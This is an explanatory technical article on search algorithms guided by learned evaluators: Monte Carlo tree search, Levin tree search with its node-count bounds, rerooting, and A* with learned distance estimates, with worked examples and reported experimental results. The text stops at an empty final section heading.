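# Bounding how far learned agents plan and explore with tree search guided by learned evaluators

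## How tree search uses learned evaluators, and what can be bounded

A program using tree search chooses an action by working out where different sequences of actions would lead. It starts from its present situation (the root) and builds a search tree by listing the available actions, then the actions that could follow each of those. With ten actions at every step, a complete tree eight steps deep has 100 million endpoints. Practical programs therefore stop early and use an estimate from an evaluation function in place of the rest of the tree. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this combination of search and evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, still worked this way. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, combined its search with neural networks.

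An *evaluator* here is any learned function that guides a search, whether it scores situations, suggests actions, estimates the distance to a goal or flags danger. A good evaluator lets a program search a far smaller tree. But evaluators make mistakes, and the worst ones tend to occur in situations unlike those in the training data. How useful a limit on the search is in such situations depends on what it restricts and what its proof assumes about the evaluator.

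### A problem with four cells

Suppose a robot starts in cell S of a row of four cells, named G, L, S and R from left to right, and cannot turn back. Moving left to L gives no reward, but then moving to G gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Moving right to R also gives no reward, but then picking up a prize there gives a reward of 6 and ends the task.

Each cell is a *state*, each thing the robot can do there is an *action*, and the amounts it receives are *rewards*. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

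A *policy* gives each available action a probability in a given state. A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a state, or from an action taken in it. The true value under the best possible behaviour, V\*, obeys an equation due to Richard Bellman, here for the case where each action leads to one definite next state s′:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') \right]$$

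So V\*(L) is 10, V\*(R) is 6 and V\*(S) is 9. A table with four cells is easy to fill in exactly, but Go has far too many positions for that, so a learned value function has to approximate the values.

### The four steps of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the most common search of this kind, adds more nodes where the results so far look promising. It runs many short simulations, each with four steps, which the review *Beyond Games* (2023) calls selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation (or backup).

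In selection, the program starts at the root and chooses one child at each node until it reaches a leaf, a node at the edge of the existing tree. In expansion, it generates the leaf's children. In evaluation, it assigns a number to the position it has reached. Early versions got this number by playing random moves to the end of the game, but versions with a learned value function can use that function instead. In backup, the program follows the path back to the root, adding one to each node's visit count and updating the node's average with the new number.

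The best-known selection rule is UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. At each node the program picks the child j with the highest score:

$$\text{UCT}(j) = \frac{w_j}{n_j} + C_p \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

Here w_j is the total return (in a game, the number of wins) from simulations through the child, n_j is the number of visits to the child, and n is the number of visits to its parent. The first term is the child's average result. The second is a bonus that grows slowly while the program visits other children of the same parent. The constant C_p sets the weight of the bonus; Plaat gives 1 and 0.1 as typical starting choices for Go programs. AlphaZero's variant, PUCT, also scales the bonus by a learned policy. When time runs out, the program usually plays the root action with the most visits, since a high average may come from only a few simulations.

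Averaging in the backup step reduces some of the error in the evaluator's estimates. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of its game, and found that in Go the averaged values were much closer to the truth than single estimates made far ahead. The likely reason is that estimates that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, so averaging helps only when the errors are in different directions.

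### What a bound can limit

The simplest limit is a *search budget*, a cap on the number of expansions, simulations or evaluator calls per decision. It doesn't determine the tree's shape, so a thousand nodes might form one long line or a wide, shallow tree.

Another kind of limit restricts which nodes the program opens. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) describes a search that keeps a fixed number of paths at each depth. A policy proposes several next actions for each surviving path, a learned value function scores them, and the program keeps only the highest-scoring ones. The search can therefore leave out an action because it scored low or because the policy never proposed it.

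Search depth can also be bounded. A program with a *horizon* of H steps looks H steps ahead and relies on the evaluator's estimates for everything after that.

A program can enforce all of these limits by counting. The quality of its answer is another matter, because a bound on lost reward takes a proof, and the proof takes assumptions. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives a clean example. Let ε be the evaluator's largest error at any state. An agent that looks H steps ahead with an accurate model, and finds the best plan over those steps, loses at most

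$$\frac{2\gamma^H \varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H}$$

compared with perfect behaviour. With γ = 0.99 and one step of lookahead, that comes to 198 times ε. With 32 steps it is about 5.3 times ε. Depth helps because the agent collects more of the reward from the model and leaves less of it to the evaluator.

Real searches meet neither condition. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates the bound with a term for model error, which grows with the horizon, and a term for how far the chosen plan falls short of the best H-step plan. Pruning can increase the second term. With a 32-step horizon and the same discount, each unit of reward that an incomplete search gives up can reduce total reward by about 3.6 units.

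More simulations do not wash out the evaluator's error either. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, studied a search of fixed depth H that calls a value function at its leaves, in problems where each action has one definite outcome. After n simulations, the expected estimate at the root differs from the true value by at most γ^H ε plus a term that shrinks, at best, like 1/√n. Only the second part falls as simulations accumulate. (They also found a gap in the original convergence proof for UCT, and had to replace its logarithmic bonus with a larger one to get their result.)

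### Exploring the tree and exploring the world

Selection inside the tree uses only computing time, so a robot can fall down a simulated staircase a thousand times without harm. What it then does in the world is a separate decision, which *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues, 2024) calls action commitment. The two decisions can require opposite approaches to uncertainty. In the paper's maze experiments, agents that knew exactly how wrong each estimate was did best when they searched optimistically and committed cautiously.

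An agent that searches only a small tree can still travel far from where it starts. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* tested a simulated point-sized agent in a maze with no rewards. At every step the agent planned 32 steps ahead, took the first action and planned again. Its leaf values came from an *ensemble*, several value functions trained for the same job, and a formula raised the value of places where they disagreed. The values of visited places fell to their true, low level, while unvisited places kept their inflated values. The agent went down every corridor and covered more ground than an agent acting at random or one that raised values in the same way but looked only one step ahead. The horizon limited the length of each plan but not how far the agent eventually travelled, so keeping an agent out of part of the world requires restricting the actions it executes.

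### What a guarantee assumes

Some guarantees hold however bad the evaluator is. One is a limit on the size of the search, such as a budget of 500 expansions. Another is that UCT never permanently stops exploring a branch, because the logarithm in its bonus grows without limit and eventually causes any neglected child to be selected again.

A guarantee that the search will eventually find the best path can be very weak, though. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2014) built a tree in which one action at each level continues along the best path and the other leads to a fixed reward. The side branches give smaller rewards with depth, and only the end of the path gives the full reward of 1, so the best path looks worse than the side branch at every step until the last. For a tree 20 levels deep, they showed that a search with a more generous bonus than UCT's needs at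 least 10^156,837 simulations to reach the end for the first time, and that UCT's own rule does worse. This happens without a learned evaluator, and every leaf returns its true reward. They also gave a safer rule with much wider bonuses, but it samples both of the root's branches almost evenly for a time exponential in the depth, even when one is plainly better.

Guarantees about quality usually assume that the evaluator is accurate, either in the worst case or on average. Worst-case accuracy limits the error at every state, as ε does above. Average-case accuracy limits only the average error, so errors at rare states can still be large. Suppose the robot's evaluator gives L, the one cell that matters, a value of 3 instead of 10 and is exact everywhere else. If L made up one in a hundred of the training examples, the evaluator's average error over those examples is 0.07, but its worst-case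 error is 7.

Training pushes down the average. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), which deals with learned value functions that steer a language model's output, defines both kinds of accuracy and grants that worst-case bounds may fail for value functions trained by standard methods. An average also depends on which states go into it. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bounds the lost reward by

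$$2H\sqrt{C \cdot \mathcal{E}}$$

where H is now the length of the whole task and 𝓔 measures how far, on average over the training data, the evaluator's numbers fail to satisfy Bellman's equation. C is the *concentrability coefficient*, which *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) explains as a measure of how well the training distribution suits the problem. Roughly, it compares how often an agent could reach each state with how often that state appeared in training. For a 20-step task with 𝓔 = 0.0001, the bound is 0.4 if C is 1 and 4 if C is 100. If the agent can reach states that training never included, C is infinite and the bound is empty.

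"States never visited" can therefore mean two things. A state is *unfamiliar* if the evaluator's training data included few or no states of its kind. It is *unexpanded* if the current search has not opened it, in which case the program has at most an estimate of it. A state can be one without the other, since a search may skip a familiar chess position or open one unlike anything in the training data. Opening an unfamiliar state reveals the rewards one step on, but the states beyond it are probably unfamiliar too, so the program is soon relying on the same evaluator again.

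### Overestimated and underestimated branches

In the four-cell example, suppose the evaluator is right about L but gives R a value of 12 when the true value is 6. Going right now looks worth 10.8, against 9 for going left, so the search expands R. There it finds the prize of 6, and the value of going right drops towards 5.4. The overestimate used up an expansion, but that expansion revealed the error.

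Now suppose the evaluator is right about R but gives L a value of 3. The estimated value is then 2.7 for going left and 5.4 for going right. The search opens R and finds the value the evaluator predicted, so nothing reveals the error about L. A search that always follows the best estimate never opens L, so the robot goes right and forgoes 3.6.

UCT's bonus is supposed to prevent this, but how soon it does so depends on the constant C_p. If we divide the rewards by ten, to bring them to roughly the scale of wins and losses, and the first visit to each cell returns the evaluator's estimate, then with C_p = 1 the search returns to L on its fourth simulation and finds the 10. With C_p = 0.1, it returns only after about 2,000 simulations, so a program with a budget of 1,000 would stop before opening L. Under either setting, one more visit to R is enough to reveal its overestimate. A search that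 prunes paths outright, as in *Q-Learning With World Models*, can't return to them later in that search.

The difference can outlast the search. If the robot trains only on states it visits, its next batch of data contains S and R but never L, and nothing in it contradicts the 3. (For costs and distances the directions swap: an estimate that is too high hides a branch, which is why A\* search, in its classic form, needs distance estimates that never exceed the truth.)

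Overestimates can still do harm, however, because the search corrects them only if it gets far enough to reach real rewards. If R had led to a long unfamiliar corridor of inflated values, each expansion would have replaced one wrong number with another. Taking the maximum over many branches makes this worse, since it favours estimates that are too high. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* warns of this, and Greshler and colleagues found that backing up maxima tended to inflate the value of uncertain states.

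An obvious remedy is to give the search a margin of error for each estimate. Greshler and colleagues give the example of two actions with estimated values of 15 ± 10 and 20 ± 2. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search keeps returning to the second, although the first deserves much more exploration given its wider margin. They trained networks on 150 mazes and tested them on new ones, where every planner did markedly worse than on the training mazes. On the new mazes, searches given the true size of each error clearly beat ordinary search, and the best of them still did so when the error sizes were off by up to 20%. But computing the true errors required solving each maze exactly, which makes the search unnecessary. Error estimates from the networks themselves, either as an extra output or from disagreement within an ensemble, were too inaccurate to produce a significant gain.

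## Levin tree search, where a learned policy limits the nodes expanded

Levin tree search is a method for deterministic puzzles where any solution will do, however long. A learned policy alone guides the search, without a value function. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and a bound on the number of nodes it expands before finding a solution. The bound holds for any policy, even a badly trained one, but its size depends on how much probability the policy gives to the solution. The method is named after Leonid Levin, whose 1973 method for searching through computer programs weighed a program's probability against its running time.

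### Ordering nodes by depth and probability

Each node in the tree stands for a sequence of actions from the root. Its depth d is the number of actions in the sequence. Its path probability π is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to those actions, so two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 have a path probability of 0.45. The program keeps a queue of nodes that it has generated but not yet expanded, and always takes the one with the lowest cost:

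$$\text{cost}(n) = \frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)}$$

If the node the program picks from the queue is a solution, the search ends. Otherwise the program adds the node's children to the queue and picks again, without running simulations or computing averages. It can also skip a state it has already reached by an action sequence that is at least as probable, provided the policy's probabilities depend only on the current state.

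The simpler method of always expanding the most probable node, regardless of depth, can run forever without finding a solution, as Orseau and colleagues showed. Their example is an infinite "chain-and-bin" tree whose root has two children with probability 1/2 each. Below the left child is a chain in which every node has a single child, so every node in it has path probability 1/2. Below the right child is a binary tree in which the probability halves at every level. The search continues down the chain forever because the next node there always has probability 1/2. It never expands a node with probability 1/4, even if the solution is only two steps from the root.

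The search opens nodes with the lowest scores first, and dividing depth by probability gives a chain node at depth d a score of 2d, which rises as the chain gets longer. A node two steps down on the right scores 2 ÷ 1/4 = 8, so the search turns to the right after at most four chain nodes. A solution five steps down on the right scores 160, so the search reaches it after opening at most 80 nodes of the chain and 31 of the binary tree.

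### Why the bound holds

Levin tree search expands at most c nodes before reaching the lowest-cost solution, where c is that solution's cost. The short proof given here uses the slightly tighter form from *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023).

Along any path the depth grows and the probability never does, so the cost always rises. The program therefore expands nodes in order of cost, and when it reaches the solution, everything it has expanded costs at most c. Those nodes form a tree. Since each leaf of that tree has a cost of at most c, its depth is at most c times its probability. Every node other than the root lies on the path to some leaf, and the path to a leaf contains as many such nodes as the leaf is deep. Hence

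$$\text{nodes} \;\le\; \sum_{\text{leaves}} d \;\le\; c \sum_{\text{leaves}} \pi \;\le\; c$$

The last step works because each node divides its probability among its children, so the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1. The count leaves out the root but includes the solution, so the search expands at most c nodes before the solution.

No other search algorithm using the same policy does much better than Levin tree search in the worst case. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) proves that for any policy and any search algorithm, there are trees on which the algorithm must expand at least (d − 2)/π nodes. These trees split at the root into several long chains. Orseau and Lelis let the algorithm run for a while, then put the solution just beyond the point the algorithm has reached on the chain where depth divided by probability is smallest.

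The bound is looser on trees that branch more. In a binary tree where the policy gives both children equal probability and the solution is ten levels down, the upper bound is 10,241 nodes, counting the root and the solution, but only 2,047 nodes have a cost no higher than the solution's. The 2023 paper's lower bound on that number is about 930.

### A ceiling on cost

The proof works for any cost limit, not only the cost of a solution. If the program stops as soon as the lowest cost in its queue exceeds some number C, it opens at most C nodes besides the root, whether or not a solution exists. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) calls a cost function *self-counting* if the number of nodes with cost at most θ never exceeds θ. Adding 1 to d/π, to account for the root, gives it this property.

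The ceiling C also limits which sequences the program can open, because a sequence of d actions must have a probability of at least d/C. With C = 10,000, the program can't open any ten-step sequence with a probability below 0.001. The requirement gets stricter with length. Ten-step sequences qualify if the geometric mean of their action probabilities is about 0.5 or higher, but hundred-step sequences need about 0.955. No sequence longer than 10,000 steps can qualify.

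A budget of 10,000 expansions limits the work equally well, but with a ceiling, anyone can check whether a particular sequence is within the limit by multiplying its probabilities, without running the search. This check doesn't test whether the sequence is safe or familiar. If the policy wrongly assigns high probability to some sequences in an unfamiliar state, those sequences fall under the ceiling, while better ones may exceed it.

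### When the policy is wrong about one step

Suppose a puzzle has one solution, ten steps long, and the policy gives each correct action a probability of 0.9. The path probability is then about 0.35, and the search needs at most 29 expansions. Now suppose that one of the ten steps leads through a kind of position the policy never learned to handle, and the correct action there gets a probability of one in a million. The bound becomes

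$$\frac{10}{0.9^9 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 26 \text{ million}$$

Giving too much probability to a useless branch matters much less than giving too little to the solution path. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the policy can only favor a useless branch by taking probability from the alternatives. As long as the actions on the solution path keep their probabilities, the bound stays the same whatever the policy does elsewhere. A value function's estimates don't have to sum to a fixed total, so it can overestimate every state in an unfamiliar region at once.

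Orseau and colleagues suggest mixing the policy with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability. With four actions and a 1% share for the uniform policy, no action's probability can fall below 0.0025. The probability of each of the nine good steps drops from 0.9 to 0.8935, while that of the bad step rises from a millionth to about 0.0025. The bound therefore falls from 26 million to about 11,000. If the policy had made no error, mixing would have raised the bound only from 29 to 31.

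This protection weakens quickly as errors accumulate. A second error of the same kind on the same path raises the bound to 3.9 million, and a third raises it to 1.4 billion. The mixing itself also raises the bound on long solutions. A rate of 1% per step can multiply it by about 150 over 500 steps. The paper therefore also describes a mixing rate that shrinks along the path, which keeps this factor from growing exponentially.

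Another option is to mix whole sequences instead of single steps, which amounts to running two searches side by side, one for each policy. With equal weights, the bound is at most twice that of the better policy. This protects well against a policy that is wrong throughout, but it helps little when a policy is wrong at only one step. In the ten-step example, it lowers the bound only to about 15 million.

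A bad policy can't make the search exceed its node limit. With a ceiling of C = 10,000, the program stops after at most 10,000 nodes besides the root, even if the policy's probabilities are random noise. If the policy gives the solution too low a probability, the program stops without finding it. Without a ceiling, the program eventually reaches any solution with a probability above zero, but it may take too long to be useful.

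### A thousand Sokoban levels

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Orseau and colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning on computer-generated levels with four boxes. The network made one 100-move attempt at each level, and by the end of training it solved about 65% of levels. It had therefore learned only from the easier levels and had never solved the harder ones.

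The researchers then fixed the policy and compared several ways of using it on 1,000 new levels:

| Method | Levels solved | Total expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Levin search, uniform policy (at most 100,000 expansions per level) | 88 | 94.4 million |
| One sampled run per level | 669 | 0.09 million |
| Up to 200 sampled runs per level | 881 | 5.8 million |
| LubyTS, up to 512 runs per level | 884 | 11.5 million |
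| Levin search, learned policy | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
| Levin search, learned policy with 1% noise | 1,000 | 5.0 million |
| LAMA planner | 1,000 | 3.2 million |

LAMA, a general-purpose planner that uses distance estimates instead of a learned policy, had the lowest total of the three methods that solved every level, but only because of two levels. On the other 998, Levin search needed about 2.7 million expansions and LAMA about 3.1 million. Levin search solved the easiest 950 levels with fewer than 160,000 expansions, around 168 each, but needed the remaining 6.4 million or so to solve the last 50, several hundred times as many per level. The researchers think the likely reason is the training, since the policy had learned nothing from levels this hard.

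The noise in the table is the 1% uniform mixture. It cut the total by about a quarter by reducing the work on the hardest levels, though it slightly increased the work on the easy ones. We would expect this pattern if a few very low probabilities were causing most of the extra work.

LubyTS, the paper's other algorithm, samples runs from the policy and restarts after lengths that follow the sequence 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on. Its bound depends on the combined probability of all solutions up to a given depth, so it does well when many solutions exist but each is improbable. In a binary tree where half the nodes at depth d are solutions, it needs on the order of d log d expansions, while Levin search needs at least 2^d. When there is only one solution, sampling repeats work that a systematic search would do once, and LubyTS left more than a tenth of the Sokoban levels unsolved.

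### Adding a distance estimate

A policy compares the actions available at one node, but it gives no direct estimate of how far that node is from a solution. Orseau and Lelis added a *heuristic*, a learned estimate h of the number of steps still to go. In the simpler version of their method, policy-guided heuristic search, the cost becomes

$$\varphi(n) = \frac{g(n) + h(n)}{\pi(n)}$$

where g is the depth, counted from 1 at the root. This is the old cost multiplied by a factor η = (g + h)/g, which is never less than 1. A ceiling C therefore still admits at most C nodes, however bad the heuristic is, because the new cost of a node is never lower than the old one.

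The bound on reaching a solution n\* is less forgiving:

$$\frac{g(n^*)}{\pi(n^*)} \;\cdot\; \eta^+(n^*) \sum_{\text{leaves } n} \frac{\pi(n)}{\eta^+(n)}$$

Here η⁺ is η adjusted so that the cost never falls along a path. The sum covers the leaves of the tree at the moment the search reaches the solution. When the heuristic gives those leaves a large distance, the sum is small, which lowers the bound. If η⁺ is 5 at every leaf and 1 at the solution, the bound shrinks to at most a fifth of its value without a heuristic. But if the heuristic is far too high somewhere on the solution path, η⁺(n\*) grows. If η⁺(n\*) is 50 and η⁺ is 5 at the leaves, the bound can be ten times worse than without a heuristic. An estimate that never exceeds the true distance keeps η⁺(n\*) at 1, so it can only improve the bound, but a network trained on examples is not guaranteed to produce such estimates.

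Orseau and Lelis also tested a version called PHS\*, which assumes that the remaining steps will be about as probable, on average, as the steps so far. Each method, trained from scratch, attempted a set of puzzles under an expansion budget and learned from those it solved. The budget doubled whenever a full pass solved no new puzzles. On 1,000 Sokoban test levels, PHS\* averaged 1,522 expansions, compared with 2,640 for plain Levin search. PUCT, AlphaZero's selection rule, solved only 229 of those levels. On a path-drawing puzzle from the video game *The Witness*, where a good heuristic was hard to learn, PHS\* needed about 50% more expansions than plain Levin search, though both solved every puzzle.

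The algorithms' results differed most on the sliding-tile puzzle, which has 24 numbered tiles on a five-by-five board. Plain Levin search solved 9 of 1,000 test puzzles, while PHS\* solved all of them with an average of 2,867 expansions. The simpler version of policy-guided search, which also used a heuristic, solved only 4. The researchers made the training puzzles by applying 50 to 1,000 random moves to the solved board, whereas the test puzzles were fully scrambled and often harder.

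### The same search with a better policy

Two years later, Orseau and colleagues kept the search rule and the 50,000 sliding-tile training puzzles but replaced the neural network with a different kind of policy. Levin tree search then solved all 1,000 test puzzles, averaging 5,667 expansions and about a quarter of a second per puzzle, which showed that the earlier weakness was in the policy rather than the search. It is unclear how much of that weakness came from the harder test puzzles, since the original network was still improving when its seven days of training ran out.

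The new policy consists of *context models*, a large set of small predictors that each use a few features of the state, such as the contents of six neighbouring cells. Each predictor gives a probability to every action. For each action, the program multiplies the predictors' probabilities together, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. One predictor can almost rule out an action by giving it a very low probability. Suppose an agent in a maze has walls to its right and below it, and has just come from the left. No single predictor uses enough information to select "up", but three of them each make one of the other actions unlikely, so the product strongly favours "up".

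Training minimises the sum of d/π over the solutions found so far, which is the search bound itself. For context models, this sum is a convex function of the parameters, so standard methods can find the best parameters for a given set of solutions. There is no such guarantee for neural networks. Even for context models, the guarantee covers only solutions the program has already found and doesn't limit the error on new puzzles. The program also mixes in 0.1% of a uniform policy so that no action has a probability of zero.

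After training on 50,000 puzzles from the ordinary Sokoban set, the approach also solved all 3,332 levels in a harder collection. It needed about 48,000 expansions per level, compared with about 2,100 on the ordinary test levels. As in 2018, search made up for the policy's weaker guidance, here by expanding more than 20 times as many nodes.

A program that learns only from solved puzzles learns nothing from the hardest ones until it solves them. In *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025) also train the program on the trees of failed searches. It learns to reach intermediate states (subgoals) in those trees, and they report that it then needs fewer search attempts to learn.

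### Restarting the search partway

Errors greatly increase the bound on the number of nodes Levin tree search expands, because the probabilities along a path multiply. In the ten-step example with mixing, one bad step led to a bound of 11,000 and two led to 3.9 million. If the program could detect after the first bad step that it was on a path to a solution, it could start a new search from there, and the effects of the two errors would add rather than multiply.

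The 2024 method does this through *rerooting*. In effect it starts a new Levin search at every node it visits and divides its effort among these searches according to weights set by a function called a *rerooter*. The rerooter might give a high weight to a Sokoban position in which a box has just reached its target. Orseau and colleagues proved a bound on the number of node visits. It depends on the visits required for the hardest stretch between two chosen restart points, multiplied by the total weight assigned and divided by the weight at the start of that stretch. Suppose a restart point lies halfway along the ten-step path, between the two bad steps, and the program meets ten equally weighted restart points in all, most of them useless. Each half then requires at most about 3,100 node visits, and the bound for the whole search is about 31,000 instead of 3.9 million.

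The researchers' own, more extreme example is a binary tree 100 levels deep with one solution at the bottom. At depth 50, 1,000 nodes are visibly marked, and the solution lies below one of them. Plain Levin search needs at least 2^99 visits in the worst case. Finding the marked nodes first and then searching below each one takes about 1,001 × 2^51 visits, roughly 280 billion times fewer. Rerooting achieves this reduction even when the number and depth of the marks aren't known in advance.

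If infinitely many misleading marks all get the same weight, the search may spend its effort on them and never find the solution. The remedy is to divide each new weight by the total so far, including itself, so that later marks have less and less influence. The bound is then at most a logarithmic factor worse than that of plain Levin search. For example, a million equally weighted, useless marks would make it about 15 times worse.

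The paper also returns to Coquelin and Munos's tree, where misleading rewards delay UCT for an astronomical number of simulations. With 20 levels, rerooting needs at most about 22 million visits when it uses a uniform policy and takes the misleading rewards as its weights. Plain Levin search, which ignores the rewards, would need about 2 million.

These results are theoretical and assume that a rerooter is given. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) builds rerooters automatically and tests them. One uses a learned heuristic to give more weight to nodes that look close to the goal. Another groups the states found so far into densely connected clusters, such as the rooms of a maze, and gives more weight to nodes in small clusters. A third adds the two weights.

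In CraftWorld, a game of gathering and combining materials, the combined rerooter cut the average number of expansions on test problems from about 306,000 to 1,350. In Sokoban it made little difference (1,736 expansions against 1,914), and each of the two simpler rerooters did worse than plain Levin search. The heuristic rerooter was also less stable in training on the three games where a wrong move can make a problem unsolvable. The researchers suggest that the learned heuristic sometimes drew too much of the search into misleading parts of the tree. Adding the cluster weights helped because they don't depend on the heuristic, so they could still guide the search when the heuristic was wrong.

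### Reasoning steps from a language model

A language model is also a policy, since it gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) used these probabilities to guide a search through reasoning steps, or "thoughts". A node is a partial line of reasoning, and its path probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or parts of words). Other searches of this kind score each step with extra model calls, sometimes to a learned verifier. Levin tree search instead uses the probabilities the model already computed when it wrote the step.

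No program can list every possible next thought, so this one samples up to three at each node and discards duplicates. The bound therefore applies only to the sampled tree, and if the model never proposes a step that the solution needs, the search cannot find the solution. The bound also covers only the time until the program reaches its first final answer, right or wrong, because it stops there. With three thoughts per expansion, the number of thoughts is at most three times the lowest cost of any answer in the sampled tree.

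The bound can be very large. If an answer takes four thoughts of 20 tokens each and every token has a probability of 0.9, its path probability is about 0.0002, and the bound allows some 55,000 thoughts. In practice, a cap on queries limited the experiments to far fewer thoughts, and on the easiest planning problems, accuracy stopped improving at a budget of 15.

Pendurkar and Sharon tested four small open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on three tasks: Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), PrOntoQA (logical deduction in three to five steps) and sorting five numbers by swapping pairs. They compared Levin search with a guided depth-first search, which follows the best-looking thought down to an answer before it considers alternatives. Each setting had a budget large enough for the depth-first search to reach an answer on every problem. Some of the results, as percentages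 of problems solved, were:

| Task | Model | Levin search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4 | 49.0 |
| PrOntoQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 27.8 | 18.8 |
| Blocksworld, 2 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Blocksworld, 12 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Sorting | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Sorting | Llama 3.2 1B | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Levin search did at least as well as the depth-first search in all 28 combinations of task and model, probably because it can leave a line of reasoning once its probability has dropped, whereas the depth-first search continues with its first choice. Continuing occasionally helped, and on four-step Blocksworld with a budget of 15 thoughts the depth-first search was slightly ahead. Neither search helped much when the model was weak. The 3B model solved no Blocksworld problems of ten steps or more with either search.

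The researchers also varied the *temperature* applied to the model's probabilities, which exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely thoughts when low and flattens them when high. On four-step Blocksworld with the 3B model, a temperature of 0.01 made Levin search behave much like depth-first search, solving 4.5% of problems within 5 seconds but only about 8.5% within 20. Temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 solved fewer problems within 5 seconds, around 3.5%, but between 10.5% and 12% within 20. At 2.0, the search spread its effort across so many thoughts that it solved only about 2% within 20 seconds.

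## A* search with learned distance estimates

Levin tree search limits how many nodes a program opens, but the solution it finds can be far longer than necessary. A\* search, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, returns the shortest path if its estimates never exceed the true remaining distance to the goal. It does not limit how many nodes the program opens to find that path.

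A\* keeps the same kind of queue as Levin search but orders it differently. For each node n it adds the cost of the path so far, g(n), to an estimate of the cost still to go, h(n):

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

The program expands the node with the lowest total, adds its children to the queue and repeats. It stops when it picks the goal from the queue, not when it first generates the goal, because another node in the queue may still lead to a shorter route. If it finds a shorter route to a state it has already expanded, it puts that state back in the queue.

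An estimate is *admissible* if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. An estimate of zero everywhere is admissible, but A\* then has to expand every state with a lower path cost than the goal. Higher admissible estimates reduce the number of states expanded. *Weighted A\** multiplies an admissible estimate by a number w greater than 1, so the search favours states that look close to the goal. It usually finishes sooner, and its solution costs at most w times the optimum.

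### Why the cost bound holds

The proof needs only that h(n) never exceeds w times the true remaining distance, h\*(n). It therefore applies both to an admissible estimate multiplied by w and to a neural network's estimates, provided they stay within that limit.

Let C\* be the cost of the best path. At any moment before the search ends, let n be the first node on that path that the program has not yet expanded at its lowest possible cost. The program has already expanded the node before n at its lowest cost, so n is in the queue and g(n) is the true cost of reaching it. Now suppose the program picks the goal, having reached it at cost C. The goal's estimate is zero, so its total is C, and this can't be higher than the total for n:

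$$C \;\le\; g(n) + h(n) \;\le\; g(n) + w\,h^*(n) \;\le\; w\,\big(g(n) + h^*(n)\big) \;=\; w\,C^*$$

With w = 1, the solution is optimal.

The proof depends on h(n), the estimate at a node n that the program has generated but may never expand. If h(n) is too high, the second inequality fails and the bound no longer follows. Estimates that are too high away from the best path don't affect the bound, and estimates that are too low only cause extra expansions. But the best path isn't known in advance, so in practice the estimate must not be too high at any state.

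The same argument also gives an absolute bound on the extra cost. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) proved in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** that the extra cost of an A\* solution is at most the largest overestimate of remaining cost anywhere on the best path. An earlier bound, for searches that never reopen a state, added up the estimate's inconsistencies from step to step. If the estimate is 3 too high at two separate states on the path and exact elsewhere, the earlier bound allows 6 extra units of cost and the newer one allows 3.

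### A cheaper route that stays closed

Suppose two routes lead from a start S to a goal G. The route through M costs 1 + 1 = 2, and the route through N costs 1 + 2 = 3. The estimate of the remaining cost from N is correct, at 2, but the estimate from M is 5 when the true cost is 1.

A\* expands S and gets a total of 6 for M and 3 for N. It expands N and finds the goal at a distance of 3. The goal now has the lowest total in the queue, so the program returns the route through N and stops. Expanding M next would have revealed the error.

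If instead the estimate for M is right and the one for N is 0, A\* expands N first and then M, so the error adds only one expansion, as the inflated value of R did in the four-cell example.

One remedy is to use two estimates and let the learned one affect only the order of the search. *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) describes *focal search*, which computes each node's total from an admissible estimate. The search considers only nodes whose total is at most w times the lowest in the queue, and uses a second function, which can be a neural network, to choose among them. The lowest total never exceeds the optimal cost, so the solution costs at most w times the optimum, however bad the second function is.

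If the admissible estimate in the example is zero and w = 1.5, the program still opens N first, because the learned function ranks it first. The goal then has a total of 3, but M has a total of 1, so only nodes with totals up to 1.5 are eligible. The program has to open M, and it finds the route of cost 2. With w = 3, it could have stopped at the route of cost 3.

*Fast and Loose in Bounded Suboptimal Heuristic Search* describes two related methods. One lowers any estimate that could break the bound, and the other searches with the unreliable estimate first and checks the bound after finding a solution. All of these methods need a separate admissible estimate, and if that estimate is weak, proving the bound can take a great many expansions.

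### DeepCubeA and ordinary regression

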